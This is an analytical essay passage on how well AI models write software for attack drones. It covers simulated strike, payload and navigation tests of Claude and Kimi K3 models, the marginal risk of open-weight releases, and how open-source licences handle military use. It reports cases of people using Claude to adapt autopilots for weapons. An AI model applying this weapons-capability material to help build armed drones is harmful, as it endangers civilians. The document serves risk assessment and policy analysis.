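Anthropic published *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) on the same day as the threat report. The company's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous uses of AI, had given models a written brief and a simulated quadcopter running Betaflight, the open flight software common on both sides in Ukraine. The simulation included wind, sensor errors and a camera. Each model wrote flight software, launched the drone, received the data an engineer would get from a test flight, and revised its code. It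 had 12 launches per trial in the strike task and 15 in the payload task. Conditions varied between launches, so a model couldn't succeed by memorising one scenario.

In the strike task, the software had to follow a vehicle marked in the first camera image and fly the drone into it. The nine settings ranged from a parked, brightly coloured car in the open to vehicles that were camouflaged, took evasive action or stood among decoys. In the payload task, a flight counted as successful if its typical drop landed within five metres of the target.

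| Success rate | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strike: parked, conspicuous vehicle | 80% | 70% | 53% | 15% | 5% |
| Strike: vehicle at road speed | 47% | 20% | 17% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Strike: all nine settings | 20% | 13% | 10% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| Payload: static target | nearly 100% | 92% | nearly 100% | 83% | 92% |
| Payload: slowly moving target | 76% | 77% | 69% | 53% | under 50% |

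Kimi K3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The other four are Anthropic's closed Claude models.

Almost all of K3's hits came in the easiest setting, against a conspicuous parked car. Each of the nine settings had five trials of 12 launches, so the 15% strike rate against the car means nine hits in 60 launches. The overall rate of 1.6% across all 540 launches also amounts to about nine hits.

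Its payload results are much better. K3 succeeded on 83% of flights against a static target and on just over half against a slowly moving one, which Claude Sonnet 5 mostly missed. But human pilots need the least help with static targets. People have dropped grenades from ordinary camera drones for years by watching the video and releasing the load themselves.

The third task was to reach a destination when satellite navigation might fail or give false positions. K3's software flew well with an accurate signal but ended up more than 100 metres from the destination in every setting with interference. When the signal dropped out, about a third of Claude Opus 5's flights ended within five metres of the destination. No model succeeded in the hardest setting, which combined a long route with repeated false signals. Since jamming is routine in Ukraine, these failures are a serious weakness for military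 use there.

### Why the scores may be too low or too high

The strike score counts every launch, including the failures a model learned from, so K3's 15% is not the success rate of its finished software. A developer with a simulator could crash thousands of virtual drones at almost no cost and keep only the final version. But each setting had only five trials, and launches in the same trial build on the same code, so one or two good trials could account for all of K3's hits on the parked car.

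Anthropic calls the results "a floor rather than a ceiling" because the models worked without internet access, a library of complete solutions or a person to study the flight data with them. A real team would have all three, and could also use existing vision software, whereas the models wrote their own tracking code. The tests therefore include an open autopilot but leave out much of the effort saved by combining an agent with other open toolkits.

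This is a good argument that people working with these models could do better in the simulator. It is less convincing as evidence of the least they could achieve with real weapons, because nobody flew the software on a physical drone. The simulated graphics were much simpler than a real landscape, which made adequate vision software easier to write but low-contrast vehicles harder to pick out. Real drones can also carry better cameras. The net effect is unclear, so an 80% success rate in the simulation can't be converted into a battlefield figure.

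Anthropic's *Project Pilot* compared simulated and real drone flights. The AI testing company Andon Labs asked 15 models to write software that would let a drone find and follow a person in an office. It divided the job into five parts and compared the models' software with software that its own staff had written with AI help. Claude Fable 5, the best model, matched or beat the staff's software on four parts in at least one of ten simulated runs, but its average result did so on only three. On a real drone, its software followed a person better than the staff's version did, but it also flew the drone into a wall that it had mistaken for a doorway.

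That crash was partly predictable from the simulation, where Fable's one consistent failure was in building a map of the office. Mapping errors then sent the real drone into the wall. This suggests that simulated tests can help predict real flight performance, at least for a slow drone in one office. A fast drone flying in bad weather while someone tries to jam it is a much harder case.

Neither set of drone tests measured uplift, or how much better people do with AI than without it. The robot-dog experiment did, but with only two small teams and a harmless task. AI might only save time for experienced weapons engineers, who could have written the software themselves, but it might give a group without programmers an ability it lacked. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not measure uplift directly and that limited access to materials and manufacturing equipment will still hold many groups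 back. It relies on the threat cases to show that real users benefit, but those cases have no comparison group either.

### How far behind the open models are

Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in this comparison. It uses the results to argue for safeguards on its own platform, research into safer open-weight models, and protecting democracies' advantage in AI chips. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, Anthropic also accuses Moonshot, K3's maker, of covertly using Claude to train a rival, and attributes more than 23 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Moonshot. Moonshot declined to comment to CNN.

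These interests are a reason for caution, but the findings are unflattering to Anthropic. Its models were the best at writing weapons software, and its customers tried to build missiles with them. The comparison would still be more convincing if an outside group repeated it. Andon Labs ran its office-drone test without giving Anthropic access to the benchmark, but the test included no open-weight models.

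K3 looks much closer to the leading closed models in general tests. *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier, Muse Spark 1.1 Undercuts Competitors* reports that it scored 57 on a broad index of useful tasks, against 60 for Claude Fable 5. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that it was at least four months behind the closed models, and more likely six. He also expected its abilities to be uneven and its practical performance to fall short of its benchmark scores. The strike results are consistent with this, and they suggest that a general score is a poor guide to how well a model writes flight software. The next open model could just as easily be better at this than its general score implies.

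*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* reports that small open models piloting drones navigated well but had trouble following the required protocol and ending the task properly. These failings probably matter less for a model that writes a drone's software in advance, because developers can test and correct the program before the drone flies.

Holder, who built a separate benchmark for drone-control software, expects most drone control to keep using simple, established techniques, with AI writing more of the code. His main exceptions are target recognition and vision-based guidance. If he is right, the limits on weight, power and speed that keep large models off small drones will matter less than they seem to, because a model can write a drone's software without running on the drone. K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, is too large to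 run on any small drone but can write a program that runs on one.

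## How much open release adds to military capability

Ukrainian workshops use Betaflight to fly attack drones, and the weapons group in Yemen had Claude adapt an open autopilot for its rocket. These cases show that people use open software for weapons. How much the software helped depends on what they would have done without it, which nobody observed.

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives a six-step framework for assessing this risk in models with downloadable weights. The analyst first identifies the threat and the people behind it, then describes the existing risk and the current defences. The analyst then presents evidence that open models add to the risk, estimates how easily new defences could offset the addition, and states the remaining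 uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects such as phishing, biological weapons and disinformation, and found six of them incomplete. In their own preliminary analysis, they found that open models added little to the risk of attackers finding software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use AI too. In the same analysis, open models added considerably to the risk of fake sexual images of real people.

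None of the seven studies concerned military use, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete study is not evidence that the risk is low. The finding on software flaws also needs redoing. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*).

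### Choosing the comparison

A fair way to judge what an open release adds is to compare it with the best alternative available to the user. For most armed groups, that is a finished consumer drone. A major power can assign its own engineers to the work or hire a contractor. Both can also use older open releases, such as ArduPilot, PX4 and Betaflight.

Withholding a model's weights leaves a major power with more alternatives than an armed group has. A state might be able to steal the weights, or it could train a copy on the closed model's answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but warned that AI data centres might not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

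The marginal contribution can be written as a difference in probability or in cost:

added probability = P(capability with the release) − P(capability without it)

saving = cost without the release − cost with it

Suppose developers publish another mature drone autopilot. The capability here is fielding, within two years, a fleet of remotely piloted attack drones whose software the owner can change. All the numbers in this example are invented to show the method.

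| Chance of success (invented) | Major power | Small state | Armed group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No open autopilot exists | 98% | 50% | 4% |
| Only the existing open autopilots | 99% | 80% | 10% |
| Existing autopilots plus the new one | 99% | 82% | 11% |
| Added by the new release | 0 points | 2 points | 1 point |
| Added by all open autopilots | 1 point | 32 points | 7 points |

The major power would get its drones with or without open autopilots, so the effect of a release is better measured by how much money it saves than by how much it raises the probability of getting them. If the major power could write its own autopilot for $50 million, adapt an existing open one for $10 million or adapt the new one for $9 million, the new release would save it $1 million and open autopilots as a whole would save it $41 million.

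The new release raises the armed group's chance from 10% to 11%, a relative increase of 10%, and the small state's from 80% to 82%, a relative increase of 2.5%. The small state's absolute gain is larger, at two percentage points compared with one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating such increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

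How much harm results from a higher probability of having drones also depends on how they are used. If the armed group would kill 200 civilians with its fleet, raising its probability of having one by one percentage point adds two expected deaths. The small state's two-point increase could lead to more deaths or fewer, depending on whether it attacks a neighbour or holds off an invasion.

### The argument that openness helps weapon makers

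The argument has four premises:

1. Makers of armed drones and military planning systems need software to fly, recognise objects or choose actions.
2. Open releases supply some of that software at a quality good enough for military use.
3. Some makers could not get equivalent software as quickly or cheaply in any other way.
4. The time and money they save allow them to field more weapons, or better ones.

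If all four are true, openness materially helps some weapon makers. This conclusion is about open software as a whole, so showing that one more release would help also requires showing that it offers something existing releases don't.

The need for software is obvious, and Operation Spiderweb and the daily use of Betaflight are good evidence of the quality of open flight code. Small workshops are the most likely to lack alternatives. Righetti and Boulanin extend the point to armed groups. They think any motivated person or group could build mobile weapons from open designs and shop-bought parts, whereas they consider nuclear and biological weapons possible only for a few well-resourced actors. So far, though, armed groups have relied heavily on finished drones.

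The claim that savings lead to more weapons has the least evidence behind it, but simple arithmetic suggests the size of the effect. A Ukrainian charity makes attack drones for about $350 each. If a closed autopilot added a hypothetical licence fee of $35 per drone, the same budget would buy about 9% fewer drones. That would matter to a unit at the front, but a shortage of motors or explosives would reduce the number of drones much more.

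### Bottlenecks, rivals and defenders

Sceptics reply that software is rarely what holds a weapon maker back. A drone maker also needs hardware, explosives, suitable training data and realistic tests. Suppose the armed group in the example has a one-in-two chance of getting each of three things: the parts, the explosives and a competent organisation. Its chance of getting all three is 12.5%. With an 80% chance of adequate software as well, its overall chance is 10%, and even perfect free software couldn't raise that above 12.5%. (The multiplication treats the four as independent, which is too simple, since a group organised enough to get explosives is probably better at getting the rest.)

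But the same code would help the group more if other things it needs became easier to get. If cheap parts became available everywhere, the group's chance would double to 20%, and the new autopilot would add two points instead of one. Data and testing are becoming easier to get, as ZIR's training on public images and the coding agents' simulated flights suggest.

A group's lack of skill may also matter less. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a professional team can strip the safeguards from an open model and re-release it for ordinary users to run. They add that the largest models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and retrain, so their danger is concentrated among well-resourced actors. An autopilot that runs on a cheap circuit board doesn't require those resources.

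Major powers can generally build their own software, which is a strong reason to expect little from closing projects to them. This argument is weaker during a war, when a substitute that arrives a year late may be of little use. A government's ability to write an autopilot also doesn't help suppliers such as the volunteers who adapt Betaflight for Russian troops.

Open code also helps defenders, most obviously in Ukraine. Tse and colleagues argue that open models let defenders build local protections faster. In their view, whether the total risk falls depends on whether those protections improve faster than the threats. Kapoor and colleagues were optimistic about software flaws partly because defenders have better access to their own systems and can repair them before an attack. A town can't fix its vulnerability to drones this way. It needs sensors, jammers or interceptors, which cost money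 even if their code is free.

Free software helps most where money is short, so it tends to favour the poorer side in a conflict, whether that is an invaded country or a militia attacking one. Ukraine probably gained more from it than Russia, which had more money for alternatives, but nobody has measured the difference.

Another objection is that closing Western projects would only send users to Chinese ones. For language models, there is good evidence that users would have Chinese alternatives. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025) found that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, against 15.8% for American developers. In September 2025, 63% of the new modified models on the site were based on Chinese ones. Autopilot users, by contrast, could keep developing the copies they have without moving to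 a Chinese project.

Chinese models may not stay open. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi Jinping called for security and control as well as open source and sharing in July 2026, and argues that Beijing has not decided how to balance them. The substitution argument can also become circular. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies count their competitors' expected releases when judging their own, each may act recklessly because it expects the others to. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, many Chinese laboratories began by building on Llama, so older American releases helped create the alternatives.

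### Many releases that each add little

Suppose ten releases over several years each raise the armed group's chance by two percentage points. Together they raise it from 10% to 30%, although every developer can truthfully report an increase of only two points. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* and Tse and colleagues both warn that risks that look acceptable one release at a time can add up in this way.

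*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two baselines for judging how much risk a model adds. One is a world without modern AI, and the other is the riskiest models already available. The second baseline moves as riskier models are released, so every model can seem safe while the total danger becomes unacceptable. Developers don't agree on which baseline to use, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that the total may therefore rise without anyone detecting it.

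Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to comparing themselves with their rivals. Such comparisons could let a company weaken its safeguards because a competitor had released a similar model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues doubt that an aviation company could persuade a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

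Interchangeable releases can also have a large combined effect even when removing any one of them would make little difference. In the invented example, the existing open autopilots raise the small state's chance from 50% to 80%. Removing any one of ArduPilot, PX4 and Betaflight might change nothing, because the other two would still be available. Each project's marginal contribution could therefore be zero, even though the three together add 30 percentage points.

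Releases can also make each other more useful. Williams and colleagues note that two models with different strengths may do more harm together than either could alone. In robotics, a new coding agent makes an old autopilot easier to adapt. Testing the agent without open toolkits would not reveal this.

The forum post *marginal risk is bs* objects to the concept of marginal risk on moral grounds, arguing that a laboratory that risks releasing a dangerous virus is not excused just because another is equally careless. That is a fair criticism of using marginal risk to excuse conduct, but the concept is still needed to predict what a decision will change. For example, a maintainer who withdraws an interchangeable autopilot may achieve almost nothing. The objection that small contributions add up therefore supports rules that many projects adopt together more than it supports blaming any one project.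 It also doesn't apply to a tenth autopilot that does nothing new, since that adds nothing to the total.

### The dispute after ChatBIT

Reuters' report on ChatBIT, a Chinese military question-answering system built on Llama, turned these arguments into a political dispute in November 2024. Michael McCaul, then chairman of the US House Foreign Affairs Committee, said it showed the need for AI export controls through a proposed law, the ENFORCE Act. Meta replied that the role of a "single, and outdated" Llama model was irrelevant when Chinese companies were releasing their own open models as fast as American companies, or faster. Meyer (2024) reports both statements in *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*.

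Some supporters of controls agreed with Meta about ChatBIT. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the Llama model weak in *China's Military Is Using Meta's AI. So What?* (2024) and judged that China had largely caught up with that generation. But it objected to Meta's plan to keep publishing stronger models, saying this would be "a grave mistake" once they had serious military or biological uses. It expected American limits on chip sales to widen the gap between the two countries, so a future release would give China much more than Llama had.

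Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* assessed ChatBIT similarly but reached the opposite conclusion. It argued that China already had models as good as America's, so restricting American open models would hand much of the world market to China. It also warned that the ENFORCE Act could effectively ban American companies from releasing weights, whereas the Foundation described the bill as covering models that make weapons of mass destruction substantially easier to develop. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Pomfret and Pang that he saw no way to keep China "out of the cookie jar" because American and Chinese scientists collaborated too much.

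Meta also publicly defended its decision to open Llama to American defence users. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024), the company's head of global affairs predicted that a worldwide open standard for AI would emerge "whether the United States engages or not", and argued that it should be American. He wrote that Scale AI was adapting Llama to help plan operations and find adversaries' weaknesses. Meta was calling Llama irrelevant to China's armed forces while promoting its value to America's. If Llama was unimportant in China because other models were available, the same reasoning applied in the United States, which had several stronger closed models.

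The gap between open and closed models narrowed during 2025, which supports the sceptics on this point and contradicts the Foundation's forecast. Chinese developers were prominent among those closing it. But a lead of several months is still worth something. If Chinese laboratories are about six months behind, publishing the best American model would save them about that long, and perhaps more if they learned from it how to build the next one. An armed group with no laboratory could gain far more than six months, provided it had the computers to run the model.

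By November 2026 the concern in Congress had widened to include American dependence on Chinese models. A joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that these models were widely used across the US economy and concluded that the country had no open-weight alternative competitive in price and performance. Its first group of recommendations is titled "Build the American Alternative". Hedlin also wants the United States to develop safer open models, and GovAI has a similar concern about Chinese models aboard American drones. These concerns are reasons to want good American models, but the Foundation's objection still applies because the Chinese military could download an open American model too.

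### Data that would settle the question

The public register of documented misuse that Righetti and Boulanin want would be a good start. Each entry should identify the software and version, the user, what the software did, how much work the adaptation took, and what else the user could have obtained. The register should also include attacks with closed consumer drones, for comparison with the open cases. It would still miss successful secret programmes and overcount weapons that leave wreckage that investigators can examine. Examining the software on a random sample of recovered drones would reduce that bias.

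Experiments could measure how people would have managed without a tool, which a register of what they used can't show. Researchers could ask matched teams to build a harmless parcel-delivery drone, giving some teams all the open toolkits, others every toolkit except the newest, and others only commercial products. They could then compare time, cost and success to estimate what the newest release adds and what openness adds in total. Results would probably differ greatly between students, small electronics firms and experienced engineers. Tse and colleagues report that most evaluations of open models still lack a systematic comparison with existing tools.

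Researchers could study how much military suppliers depend on open releases by recording how long they take to switch, and what it costs them, when a project changes its licence, ends support for a version or loses its main sponsor. If small drone makers replaced an autopilot within weeks at little expense, the case that any single release matters would be weak. If they stopped production for months while large contractors carried on, that would be good evidence that open release mainly helps those who can't build their own.

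## What open-source licences can and cannot forbid

A developer who finds their autopilot in an attack drone may want to change the licence to forbid this use. Copyright gives the developer some power to do that, but the standard open-source licences deliberately give most of it up, and any remaining restrictions are unusually hard to enforce against armies.

### Permission with conditions

Copyright protects code as soon as someone writes it, so nobody else may copy, change or distribute it without the owner's permission. A licence gives that permission, usually with conditions. If a user breaks a condition, the permission no longer covers their copies, and the copyright holder can sue for infringement. In 2008 a US appeals court, the Federal Circuit, confirmed in *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a dispute over model-railway software, that this also applies to code that its owner gives away. The court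 later applied the same rule to the US Navy in *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States*. The Navy had agreed to use a tracking tool to limit how many people ran a graphics program at once, but it did not, so its copying was an infringement.

A ban on military use is less straightforward, because copyright covers copying and changing a program, not what a machine does while the program runs. The ban therefore has to make permission to copy depend on the copier's purpose. Richard Stallman founded the free-software movement and wrote the GPL, the main copyleft licence. In *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, he argues that such a condition stretches copyright law dangerously, much as if a book came with conditions on how readers could use the information in it. He thinks it unclear whether courts would enforce such terms.

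The common permissive licences (BSD, MIT and Apache 2.0) allow use for any purpose, including military use. Besides attribution, Apache 2.0 requires users to mark changed files and includes some patent terms, but a missile maker can meet these conditions as easily as anyone else.

Clause 6 of the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) rules out any licence that restricts use "in a specific field of endeavor". The clause's main purpose was to stop licences from excluding businesses, and its examples are commerce and genetic research, but the wording also covers warfare. Clause 5 forbids discrimination against persons or groups, so a licence can't exclude armies by name either. The definition also bars licences from incorporating export restrictions, though they may remind users that such laws exist.

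In the United States, calling restricted software open source can also be false advertising. The database company Neo4j combined a copyleft licence with an extra restriction on selling the software. A rival removed the restriction from the licence and advertised its own version as free and open source. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Court affirms it's false advertising to claim software is Open Source*, an appeals court agreed that this was false advertising because the restriction still applied, so the software was not open source. A robotics company that advertised a toolkit as open source while banning military use might face a similar complaint from a competitor.

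### One vehicle under three licences

Suppose a defence firm takes an open-source navigation toolkit, improves its route planner, tests the result for a year and sells 200 unmanned supply vehicles to its country's army.

If the toolkit is under a BSD licence, the firm has to give the army only the attribution notices. O'Reilly's *The GPL, LGPL, and Mozilla Licenses* confirms that someone who modifies BSD code does not have to release the new source code.

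The GPL requires much less of a military supplier than its reputation for forcing companies to publish their work suggests. Section 2 of the Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License version 3* (2007) lets anyone make, run and change copies without conditions as long as they don't "convey" them, which roughly means passing copies to somebody else. A supplier can therefore test its own version for a year without publishing it. It may also send that version to an outside programmer who works only for the supplier and under its direction. The Free Software Foundation's *GPLv3 Final Discussion Draft Rationale* (2007) explains that the supplier can make this programmer keep the supplier's own changes confidential, but not the parts that came from other contributors. The foundation kept the exception narrow so that companies couldn't use it to supply customers.

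The duty to disclose begins when the firm delivers the vehicles. The firm must then license the modified toolkit to the army under the GPL and provide the source code, including the improved route planner. It doesn't have to send anything to the toolkit's original developers or to the public. The army may publish the code or give it to a competing contractor for repairs, and the firm can't use a confidentiality agreement to prevent that. But the army doesn't have to publish the code, and it would owe source code to someone else only if it passed on copies of the software, for example by giving some of the vehicles to an ally.

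The firm can supply the source code with the vehicles, or give the army a written offer to provide it later. The offer must last at least three years, and longer if the firm still sells spare parts or support. It must also extend to "anyone who possesses the object code" (the compiled program). Read literally, that would include an enemy who captured a vehicle. A sensible arms company would avoid this problem by supplying the source code at delivery.

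The firm can keep separate programs closed, as drone makers can with software that runs beside ArduPilot. A mission planner that only exchanges messages with the toolkit might count as separate even if it runs on the same computer, though the boundary between two programs can be disputed. If a secrecy rule stopped the firm from giving the army the rights the GPL requires, section 12 would forbid the firm from delivering the GPL-covered software at all.

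Version 3 of the GPL also has a rule against locked devices, which are supplied with source code but will not run a changed version of it. The manufacturer must hand over any keys needed to install changed software, but only for a "User Product", which means a consumer product or something for the home. An armoured supply vehicle is neither, so its manufacturer can legally give the army the code and still lock the vehicle. Small drones are less clear. The licence classifies a product by how people typically use that class of product, regardless of how a particular buyer uses it, and treats doubtful cases as consumer products. An army that buys ordinary camera drones may therefore be entitled to the keys.

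If the toolkit's licence bans military use, disclosure doesn't help, because the firm has no permission for that use. It is probably in breach from the first day of testing, before it has a vehicle to sell. It can ask the copyright holder for a separate licence or use different software.

| Stage | BSD | GPLv3 | Licence with a military ban |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In-house development and testing | Nothing to disclose | Nothing to disclose | Not permitted |
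| Delivery to the army | Notices and licence text | Source code of the modified toolkit, to the army | Not permitted without a separate licence |
| Release to the public | Not required | Not required | Does not arise |
| Keys for installing changed software | Not required | Required only for consumer-type products | Does not arise |

### Attempts to write a ban

Programmers have been trying to keep armies from using their software for more than twenty years. An "Antiwar License" came up on the Open Source Initiative's mailing list in March 2003. The lawyer Rod Dixon replied in *Antiwar License* (2003) and suggested offering the software under two licences, one of which would have its own conditions for government and military users.

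The best-known early attempt to forbid military use came from the GPU project, which let people pool the computing power of their PCs. In 2006 its developers added a clause to the GPL that prohibited anyone from modifying or running the program to harm a human being, or from letting people come to harm through inaction. The clause was based on Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics. Tiziano Mengotti, the developer behind it, told the journalist Tina Gasperson that its purpose was to prevent military use, since open-source systems could steer warplanes and rockets. His co-developer Rene Tegel was less sure that a licence was the right place for it, and recalled that he owed his freedom to the armies that had defeated the Nazis.

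The developers admitted that the no-military-use clause conflicted with the Open Source Definition. Libology's blog post *No Military Use GPL clause* (2006) responded that people who want to control who uses their software should keep it closed. Stallman also objected to the clause, but told Gasperson that it wasn't "entirely vacuous" and that nobody could dismiss it as legally void.

Section 7 of GPL version 3, published in 2007, was meant to let anyone who receives a program under the GPL remove further restrictions added to the licence. In the Neo4j dispute, however, a US district court read the matching provision in a related licence, the AGPL, more narrowly. It held that the provision stops users from adding restrictions but doesn't limit the original copyright owner. The Open Source Initiative's *User beware* argues that this contradicts the drafters' stated intention to cover such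 owners. The question was before an appeals court in January 2025, according to the Software Freedom Conservancy's *SFC Files Amicus Brief in Support of Users' Rights under AGPLv3§7* (2025). If the district court was right, a company that wrote all of its own toolkit could add an enforceable military ban to the GPL. A project that includes other people's GPL code still couldn't, because it is only a user of that code.

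Roboticists have drafted their own bans, without much success. *Non-Military Open Source License* (brean, 2016) sketches a licence for projects such as mobile robots that would allow commercial use but not military use. By 2025 the draft had 13 stars on GitHub and nobody had forked it.

The programmer Coraline Ada Ehmke published the Hippocratic License in 2019. It forbids uses that violate human rights, and its third version lets developers add optional modules, including one against military activities. Without that module, an army could use the software as long as it respected human rights. This is closer to what many developers want than a ban on all military use, but it is much harder to apply. To decide whether an army had infringed copyright by copying the software, a court might first have to decide whether a particular strike was lawful.

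Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL, attach a list of forbidden uses to a model and require anyone who passes the model on to include the list. The language model BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion both came out under versions of this licence in 2022. Both versions forbid uses such as exploiting children and making some automated decisions about people's legal rights, but neither contains a general ban on military use.

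Whether a ban is legally binding also depends on where the developer puts it. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) distinguishes use policies from model cards, the information sheets that accompany many releases. A model card may list uses that the developer considers out of scope, but it isn't legally binding. A "for research only" note in a robotics laboratory's documentation is presumably not binding either if the code has an MIT licence.

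### Llama's ban and Meta's exceptions

Meta's Llama models carry the most prominent ban on military use. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits military and warfare uses, espionage, and work on items covered by the main US arms-export rules. It applies to planning and development as well as to finished weapons. The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* requires users to follow the policy, so the ban is part of the licence. Meta's *Use Policy* contains the same prohibition for Llama 3.

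Meta can exempt anyone from the ban by giving separate permission, and in November 2024 it did so for US national security agencies and their contractors. Clegg named 14 partner companies, including Lockheed Martin, Anduril and Palantir, and said Oracle was using Llama to condense aircraft maintenance documents for technicians. Kaplan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* that Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand had received access since late 2024. He added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union to the list. Government agencies and others with a prohibited use can write to Meta, which says in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* that it will decide case by case.

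The public Llama 4 policy still forbids all military use, although Meta wrote it after making the American exception. Meta then decides which armed forces to exempt. In effect this is the two-licence scheme that Dixon suggested in 2003, and it gives a private company a say in which countries may use the model for defence. Ukraine is not among the countries Kaplan names, so a Ukrainian drone maker would need Meta's individual permission to use the model lawfully for military purposes, while Lockheed Martin already has permission.

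Meta's newest open model, the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer, has different terms. According to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), Meta released it in August under Apache 2.0, which doesn't ban military use. The *Meta AI* page of Baseten, a model-hosting company, mentions a usage policy as well. If that policy forbids military use and binds everyone who downloads the model, Muse Glimmer isn't open source by the standard definition, despite its Apache licence. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reported that Meta also planned to release the weights of a larger model, Muse Spark 1.2.

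DeepSeek made a similar change earlier. The licence for its V3 model, released in December 2024, banned military use, but a month later the company released R1 under the MIT licence. A Chinese military unit that installs R1 itself breaks no licence term. If the unit uses one of the smaller versions that DeepSeek built on Llama, Meta's ban on military use still applies, at least on paper.

| Model | Terms for the weights | Military use |
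| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4 | Meta's own licence | Banned, with exceptions that Meta grants |
| Muse Glimmer | Apache 2.0, possibly with a usage policy | Apache 2.0 allows it |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MIT | Allowed |
| OpenVLA (robot control) | Inherits Llama 2's terms | Banned |
| π0 and π0.5 (robot control) | Apache 2.0 for the openpi package | Allowed |

The ban on military use of OpenVLA also covers army robots that clear mines, though few people who worry about weapons would want to stop such robots.

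### Why bans are hard to enforce

A copyright holder can act on a breach only after finding out about it. Meta confirms in its FAQ that it can't see what people type into a downloaded Llama model or what the model produces. ChatBIT came to light because its developers published a paper. Enforcement is often opaque even for models that run on the developer's own servers. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that all ten leading developers it examined in 2023 published rules on use, but only three disclosed how they enforced them.

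Software on secure military networks is harder still to monitor. *Federal Circuit Vacates $12.7M Software Infringement Award Against Government* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes what happened to 4DD, a company that licensed data software to the US Defense Department in 2013. Someone switched off the program's built-in copy detection for security reasons, and the main contractor made thousands of unauthorised copies. While 4DD was negotiating payment, a government official ordered every copy deleted. A court later penalised the government about $1.1 million for destroying the evidence. If an army downloaded a volunteer project's code anonymously, the project would know far less about how its code was used than 4DD did, which had a contract and a paying customer.

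In the United States, a developer with proof that the government infringed their copyright can only sue the United States for money in the Court of Federal Claims, generally within three years of the infringement, under the U.S. Code's *Patent and copyright cases* (section 1498 of title 28). The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *27.201-1 General* adds that no court can order the government to stop. The developer also can't sue a contractor that infringed with the government's authorisation or consent. *Immunities and Defenses for Government Contractors*, also by Wiley, describes the same protection. Section 1498 doesn't cover claims that arise in a foreign country.

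A licence that bans military use therefore cannot keep software away from the US armed forces. At most it makes the government pay, and the payment can be small. The Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. US* (2025) reports that the Navy installed the German company's graphics program on more than 429,000 computers and had to pay $154,400, or about 36 cents per computer. The court based that sum on what the two sides would have agreed in a hypothetical negotiation, given how much the Navy had actually used the program. In a separate case against the government, 4DD sought more than $5 billion and won $12.7 million. In July 2026 the Federal Circuit sent that award back for recalculation, partly because the lower court had given too much weight to later events that hurt 4DD's case, so the final sum may be higher. But it also ruled that the government never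 owes extra damages for deliberate infringement.

Both companies sold their software, so the courts had prices to start from. An autopilot that its developers give away has no price, and developers who object to weapons might have refused any offer. A court would probably find it difficult to decide how much to award them. The statute does guarantee a minimum, which is $750 per work under current copyright law.

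A developer who sues a foreign army for breaking a licence is unlikely to succeed. Courts in many countries refuse to hear most claims against another state over its military activities. The developer could sue in the army's own country, but the state that broke the licence also runs the courts there. Stallman makes this point about torture, arguing that licences depend on states for enforcement and that a state that wants to torture people will ignore the licence. Private arms companies are easier to sue, particularly in countries where the developer can get a fair hearing.

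Changing the licence later has little effect on code already released. Rights under GPLv3 are irrevocable for anyone who meets its conditions, and Apache 2.0 contains a similar term. The BSD and MIT licences don't mention revocation, but a developer who tried it would have to overcome years of reliance by thousands of users. Anyone who disliked a new military ban could keep developing the last version without it as a fork, a separately maintained copy. Auterion, which already writes more than a third of the contributions to PX4, could do this without much trouble.

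PX4 could add a ban on military use more easily than ArduPilot. PX4's permissive licence allows new versions under stricter terms, so its maintainers could add a ban without asking every past contributor. ArduPilot's maintainers can't, because its developers contributed under the GPL, which prohibits extra restrictions on their code. They would have to get each contributor's consent or rewrite that contributor's code. Consent would be hard to get, because some contributors will have died or lost interest, and others work for companies with military customers.

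Even a proven violation of the GPL may have few consequences for an arms company. A first-time violator who fixes the problem within 30 days of being notified gets its rights back permanently. Customers keep their rights even if their supplier loses its licence, so an army could go on using a contractor's software.

### What a ban can still do

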